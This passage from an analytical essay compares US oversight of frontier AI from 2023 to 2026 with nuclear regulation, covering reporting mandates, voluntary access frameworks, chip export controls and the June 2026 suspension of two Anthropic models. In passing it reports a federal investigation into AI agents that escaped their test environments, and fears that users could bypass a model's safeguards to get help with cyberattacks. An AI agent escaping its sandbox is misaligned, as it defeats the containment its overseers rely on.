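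Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. This assumes that the United States and China cooperate and open the manufacturers' customer records. Without such help, smugglers brought the equivalent of an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Public lists are also incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines but captures only an estimated 10–20% of the total.

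These gaps leave room for a modest secret cluster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the leading machines had more than 100,000 chips in early 2025, so the largest cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out would have roughly matched a leading private machine then. It would have less than half a percent of the computing power that Berg and Ho describe. A state could use it for military work, but could hardly overtake private developers by scale alone.

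Staff and spending could also reveal a covert project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI, or to the design and manufacture of its chips, at hundreds to thousands, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. It also expects a covert project's purchases of chips and other data-centre parts to leave a money trail. If several hundred well-known researchers left their companies and stopped publishing, their colleagues would notice. Tracking staff may become less effective over time, since AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that advanced AI lets research continue with fewer people. Its author also guesses that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, so even a closely watched company could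 keep a recent breakthrough secret.

The hardest project to detect would be secret work that a government paid a company to run in an existing, publicly known data centre. Satellite images would show nothing new, and the company's chips would all be accounted for. Evidence would have to come from contracts, security clearances and employees willing to talk.

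## Did the United States build a nuclear-style authority over AI?

A licensing regime cannot be secret, so the public record is enough to show whether the United States created one for AI. Between 2023 and 2026, two presidents tried executive orders, memoranda and voluntary pledges, most of which relied on the companies' consent. The main exception came early in that period and lasted less than fifteen months.

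### The duty to report

President Biden's administration began with voluntary pledges from AI companies. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others pledged to test their models' security, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Sixteen companies had signed by the end of 2024, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, but only some would say whether they planned to keep the pledges under the next president.

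Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from every company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or intended to (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Each company had to tell the government about its training runs, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and how the model had performed when testers tried to make it do harm. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

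Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and met a standard for fast internal connections. A cluster running at that speed would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations, so an owner could have to report its machines before training any model large enough to report.

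The legal basis was the Defense Production Act. This law gives priority to government orders and lets the president demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a firm's "premises or property", as the Commerce Department noted when it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). To fit AI into a law about military supply, the department argued that arms makers would need these models to stay competitive, so the government had to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

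On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly, covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have had to file seven quarterly reports without changes before it could stop. Companies that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

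A company that had reported a training run could go ahead without waiting for an answer, even if officials thought the plan was dangerous, whereas a reactor builder had to wait for a permit.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The Commerce Department had not yet finalized its rule. The Defense Production Act remained available, and in May 2026 the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein, in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, urged the administration to use it for a quarterly survey of the laboratories, including models that companies used only internally. They also suggested using another section of the act, which lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Companies could then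 agree not to release models with certain capabilities. In their view, the government could restore compulsory reporting without a new law, and Trump had chosen not to.

### A testing institute and a research mission

Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024, mostly gave instructions to government agencies. According to the text in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), it made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the main government contact for companies on testing. The institute would lead unclassified tests of models before and after release for risks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemical weapons and systems that act on their own. The Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons laboratories, would lead on nuclear risk. Biden's 2023 order had already required the department to develop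 tools for checking whether a model's output could create nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

Companies took part in this testing voluntarily. The memorandum required the institute to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days (Center for Health Security, 2024). The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FedScoop, so this was a modest target.

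The memorandum's policy on foreigners was also nearly the opposite of that in the atomic-energy law of 1946. It made admitting highly skilled foreign AI specialists to work in the United States a national security priority, and directed the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to help bring them in.

In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to evaluate models that companies chose to submit. By 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in taking part, according to The Cairo Review. It reports that the department published a page about the new participants and quickly took it down, and attributes the removal to arguments inside the government over how to handle the most capable models without a clear legal framework.

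The Genesis Mission makes the Energy Department a developer of AI and a partner to private companies, but gives it no authority over anyone else's models. Trump launched the mission in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission uses the department's supercomputers and scientific data to develop AI for research. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the department to use it for national security work as well, including through partnerships with private companies.

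### Thirty days of voluntary access

The administration became more interested in frontier models once some of them were good at hacking. After Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, it drafted an executive order on early government access to models. Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, allowed up to 30 days.

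Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had until August 1 to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could do three things:

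- ask whether a model under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model;
- work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so the framework would not cover a model that was bad at hacking but could help design a dangerous biological virus.

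The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as the legal basis for such a requirement, but the clause does not ban licences, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), thought that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight, and advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

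Later that week Trump signed the memorandum that added national security work to the Genesis Mission. It also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called Biden's memorandum outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. The new memorandum relies mainly on the government's power as a customer. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had argued with Anthropic over who could set limits on military use.

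The memorandum offers "willing" companies threat intelligence, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. Nuclear contractors had to follow similar security measures. An AI company can decline the help, and if it sells nothing to the government, it cannot lose a government contract for doing so.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Each company that signed promised to monitor its models during training and use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each also promised to set up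 an internal team to check these controls, work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of its board oversee both.

Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing" and "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should rely so heavily on self-policing after recent hacking incidents. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in a later law. Without such a law, the Accord has the same legal weight as the 2023 pledges, and it sets no penalties. An outside auditor could still matter a good deal if it published its findings, but the Accord only requires a report to the company's board.

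Five days later Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the others are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence…'* (2026). Stan reported at the time that the force had no statutory authority and no budget.

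On October 15 the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility".

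The force could not punish anyone itself, but its members run agencies that have legal powers. When Trump appointed him, Ferguson's commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Companies therefore have more reason to cooperate with Ferguson than the force's legal status suggests.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force organises the department's criminal and civil AI cases, keeps investigations from conflicting, recommends enforcement priorities and serves as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force. At its request, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organisations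 and companies that break the law. It also advises on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force can therefore help prosecute violations of existing law, but it cannot require a developer to get permission.

On December 3 officials met the signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. According to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards were due by January 31, 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. In early December it was too early to know whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

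### Own, license, inspect, stop, punish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest thing the United States has to a civilian AI agency, but it has almost none of the powers the Atomic Energy Commission had. Other parts of the government hold some of those powers.

| Power | Atomic Energy Commission | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Rest of the federal government, late 2026 |
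|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Fissionable material and, from 1946 to 1954, almost all the plants that made it | No | Its own computing facilities, but no leading AI laboratory |
| License | Private reactors, mainly after 1954 | No | No |
| Inspect | Licensed plants and their records | Only models that companies submit | The Defense Production Act allows demands for records and inspection of premises |
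| Stop | Could refuse or revoke a licence | No | No general power over releases, though officials restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Punish | Could revoke a licence; courts could jail offenders | No | Agencies can end contracts; prosecutors and regulators can enforce existing law |

US authority over AI comes closest to its authority over nuclear technology in inspection. The Defense Production Act gives the president powers similar to those of an atomic inspector, and the January 2024 survey showed that the government could use some of them on AI companies.

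California passed its own law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and lets the state's attorney general seek fines. It does not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### A security apparatus, or oversight by consent?

Some observers see the measures of 2026 as the first stage of a security apparatus. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare 2026, in *Arms Control Today*) describes a shift from giving companies a relatively free hand to a "more cautious, custodial stance". The Cairo Review calls the result of the June order "state access without formal state control" and regards soft nationalisation as already under way. It cites reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access and regular consultation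 before major launches, even though the order described this as voluntary.

The choice of agencies is good evidence for this view. In 2023 and 2024 the Commerce Department had the main role and used a public threshold. By late 2026 the NSA was setting a classified threshold and the director of national intelligence was leading the president's task force. These offices are used to secrecy and would be well placed to run a stricter system if a crisis led to one.

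The government's legal powers over AI companies weakened. Companies had to answer the government's questions in 2024, but the 2026 order only invited them to share their models. Industry objections helped delay that order, and the access period in the signed version was a third as long as in the draft. Security officials gained influence over AI, but they did not receive sweeping legal powers like those given to the civilians who took over atomic energy from the Army in 1946.

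The law as it stood in early December 2026 is therefore better described as voluntary oversight under a security label, though that description is a less reliable guide to how officials would act in an emergency. The restriction on Anthropic's models showed that they could interfere with a release if they were alarmed enough, even though, as The Cairo Review points out, it remained unclear who had the authority to decide. A clearer test would be a company refusing the 30 days of access and releasing a covered model anyway. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary in practice, as its text says. If it lost a contract or suddenly came under investigation, that would suggest an informal licence already existed.

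The United States partly met the licence marker in 2024, because it had compulsory reporting, and again in 2026, because officials restricted particular models without a licensing law. No federal rule required a developer to obtain approval before training or releasing a model.

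## Were AI chips controlled like nuclear materials?

American companies could train AI models without a permit, but Nvidia needed an export licence to ship its better AI chips to China. These licences were the closest the United States came to nuclear-style control of AI, and they continued in some form under both Biden and Trump. Nuclear suppliers also check what happens to sensitive items after selling them, so nuclear controls are a demanding standard for judging the chip rules.

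### How states control nuclear supplies

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to sell nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA can inspect the material. The treaty does not list the equipment. A group of supplier states, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to write that list and published it in 1974. It is called the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the need for inspection.

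In May 1974 India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included the Soviet Union and France, then outside the treaty. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell trigger-list items to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, on all its nuclear activities. Each of the 48 member governments applies the group's guidelines through its own export law, not under a treaty. In 2008 the members made an exception for India.

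Safeguards rest on bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors compare the records with what they can measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104 kg, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits.

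### A limit on computing speed

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips and some chipmaking equipment to China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau justified the controls on the grounds that such chips can train AI models that help design weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, as well as advanced conventional weapons and surveillance tools.

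The limit depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

That is more than three times the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore sold China two models, the A800 and H800, with slower connections but much the same computing power.

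In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stopped buyers from getting around the limit by using more, smaller chips. A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. A lower tier covered weaker chips, which companies could send to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including some in the Middle East, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them.

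Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below both tiers. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368. One part of the lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400. The other began at a density of 3.2, and the H20's density is about 2.9 if it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100. But the chip kept very fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model than for training one.

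Nuclear suppliers also design products to stay under a limit. Many research reactors burn uranium enriched to just below 20%, the level at which the IAEA classifies it as highly enriched. That limit has a basis in physics that the chip limit lacks. A bomb made from less enriched uranium would be impractically large, but a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

### The machines that make the chips

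China could avoid the limits on foreign chips by making its own, so the 2022 rules also covered manufacturing equipment. The United States could not enforce the equipment limits alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms make other essential tools.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for some of ASML's second-best machines. The Dutch government had kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened American controls again in December 2024. Some of these controls cover goods made abroad with American technology,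 so a foreign company may need an American licence to sell its own product.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are the part of the chip regime that most resembles the nuclear trigger list, which also covers equipment for making dangerous material. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, Washington's main rival, from the start, and the Soviets had their own reasons to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The chip arrangement had three main members and was aimed at China, the world's second-largest economy, which therefore had a strong reason to build its own suppliers.

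### A worldwide rule, then licences for a share of the money

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for close allies and small orders, and it also covered the weights of some AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions. That is close to the nuclear bargain, in which a buyer gets the technology by agreeing to safeguards. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

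The new administration's policy on the H20 changed even faster. It stopped exports of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. The Affiliates Rule extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to the firms they owned, but the government suspended it in less than two months because of trade talks with Beijing. Its new effective date was November 10, 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

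On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip with the H100's computing power and more memory. The United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Whether the charge is an import tariff or an export tax matters legally, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised import tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance. The export rule also required an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment in the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so the test would bring them into the country, where the government could charge an import duty before they went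 on to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such applications. They would now judge each one on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory was not too fast. The exporter had to certify, among other things, that:

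- sales to China would not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed;
- total shipments of the product to China would be at most half of those to customers in the United States;
- the buyer would screen its own customers and keep out unauthorised remote users.

Several of these conditions protect the supply of chips to American companies. Like a nuclear supplier, the bureau considered whether the buyer would misuse the product, but it also considered whether Americans already had enough chips. Oddly, a Chinese company had some chance of approval if it applied to receive H200s in China, while officials still presumed that they would refuse the same chips for its data centre in another country.

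According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, licensing data that Congress released in November 2026 showed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Fewer may have been delivered, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying American chips. Even so, no nuclear supplier has offered to permit sales of weapons-grade material to its main rival in return for a quarter of the price.

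### Control after delivery

After the Diffusion Rule ended, companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand could buy the best chips without a licence and rent their computing power to Chinese firms. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing is shipped to the customer.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tried to close this gap and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The main change, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is that an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that work together count as one, so an operator cannot stay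 below the limit by splitting a large customer between buildings.

Like nuclear safeguards, the rule continues to apply to chips after they are sold. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after delivery, its operator needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already doing this had 90 days to get one. The bureau also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

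The remote-access rule has a weaker legal basis than nuclear safeguards, which a state accepts by treaty. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Congress had not passed the bill. The firm also notes that the bureau credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, a sign of disagreement inside the government.

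The rule is also hard to apply in practice, because it exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced AI models. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium or measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but someone who visits a data centre cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they are ranking videos or training a model.

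The day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator that serves Alibaba, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in response, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Malaysia also planned to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. These records would be a first step towards accounts like those that countries keep of nuclear material for IAEA inspectors to check.

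### How many chips leaked?

Criminal cases give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If all of it was AI servers, at about $35,000 per chip, the servers would have held about 70,000 chips. That is only about a quarter of Epoch AI's low estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, which is 290,000 H100s.

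Mint reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put smuggled chips at about 22% of the computing power available to China in 2026, and remote access at 24%. The smuggling share depends on two uncertain numbers, the quantity of diverted chips and China's total supply. Epoch AI's estimates show the uncertainty better, because the highest is more than five times the lowest. Nuclear accounting is also uncertain, but the IAEA's disputes are about kilograms of material at a specific plant.

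One reason for the difference is the number of inspectors. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers abroad to cover the whole world. That number was due to reach 20 by the end of 2026, and perhaps 65 a year later if Congress agreed to pay for them. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors for far fewer sites. A single officer could also be easy to fool. According to an indictment, one visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's Nvidia servers and saw dummies with stickers peeled off the real machines. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

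Software might do some of this work. One method of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a computer in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 km, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up. The method cannot locate a chip that is offline, although a long silence would be a reason to send an officer. It also would not detect a Chinese customer renting the chip from abroad, because it measures only the chip's location.

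Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built such a tool, which customers could choose to use. It opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory and require companies to report diverted chips. In late November 2026, after a scandal over whether a customer had diverted chips to China, Nvidia changed its policy to require foreign firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power to use its tracking software, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The software already monitored more than 100,000 processors, about half a percent of the 20 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Congress was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence act, but in early December it was still up to the seller whether to require these checks.

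### Are chips the uranium of AI?

Several of the proposals that Hatz reviewed treat chips as AI's equivalent of fissile material. The strongest argument for this is that chips are physical objects that developers cannot do without, whereas researchers can copy data and algorithms freely. Chips are also harder to obtain than uranium in one important way, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, while many countries mine uranium and several enrich it. Chinese companies rented data centres abroad and bought smuggled chips, at considerable cost and risk, which suggests that they could not easily replace American chips with their own.

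The comparison is weaker on other points:

| | Nuclear supplies | AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty basis** | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with guidelines agreed among suppliers | None; American rules, with Dutch and Japanese controls on equipment |
| **Suppliers** | 48 governments in one group, including rivals | A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea |
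| **Checks after delivery** | IAEA measurements, seals and cameras | A few American officers, and Nvidia's own checks |
| **Sale for revenue** | Suppliers profit from sales, but payment does not buy an exemption from safeguards | The government takes 25% of the proceeds from H200s |
| **Worth of a diverted unit** | 8 kg of plutonium is about one bomb | One chip is worth very little; tens of thousands can train a large model |

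The last row can be made more exact by estimating a "significant quantity" of H100 chips from President Biden's 2023 order, which used 10^26 operations as its threshold for a model that companies had to report. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. One chip would then complete about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach 10^26 in that time. They would cost close to $900 million at $30,000 each.

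Losing one small shipment of chips matters much less than losing 8 kg of plutonium, so chip controls can slow a rival down even if some chips are smuggled. The roughly 760 chips that the November rule lets a Chinese company rent would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But if the 900,000 chips that Washington approved for China were all as fast as the H100, they could perform about 30 training runs of that size at once. Export licences could therefore matter as much as smuggling.

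Chips also lose their value faster than fissile material. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and a bomb needs as much of it today as it did decades ago. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, and better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less computing power. The IAEA has used the same "significant quantities", its estimates of how much material could be enough for a bomb, since the 1970s. American officials first set their limit for chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and just over three years later they were willing to consider sales to China of chips with more than four times that.

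The moving limit makes sense if the aim is to keep China a certain distance behind. Nuclear suppliers try to stop a state from getting its first bomb, and they have failed once it has one. American officials never expected to leave China without advanced AI. According to Mint, researchers in both countries thought that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones in late 2026. Because a lead can grow or shrink, an administration can give up some of it for money or for progress in trade talks, which would be much harder under a policy meant to prevent any bomb at all.

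AI chips are a good equivalent of uranium for designing a control system because they are countable and come from few places. American policy used those advantages to compete with one rival, and it gave American buyers priority. That approach fits the arms-race framing better than the nuclear one.

The United States partly met the marker for controlled inputs from October 2022 onwards. Exports of the most advanced chips to China needed a licence throughout that period, and by November 2026 so did some uses of chips that were already abroad. But a company could buy 100,000 of the best chips inside the United States without government permission, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had also covered domestic sales of uranium ore.

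## Was an AI model ever controlled like nuclear know-how?

A country that cannot buy enough chips can still benefit from someone else's model by stealing the weights or using the model over the internet. American export law covers know-how as well as goods. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to stop a model that was already on the market, the only known case of its kind.

### Eighteen days in June

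Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law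 firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for everyone.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the decision, but officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

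David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a different account. He said that the bypass was serious and that the administration had turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the government did not publish its evidence and most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic.

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 members, all American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but Anthropic knew who its users were.

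Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

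### How one letter shut down a service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American law on exports of civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a rule listing which items need a licence and for which destinations, as it did for AI chips.

The bureau can also impose a licence requirement by writing privately to a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore describes the tool as familiar but the breadth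 of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Showing a controlled design to a French colleague in Boston, for example, counts as an export to France. The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

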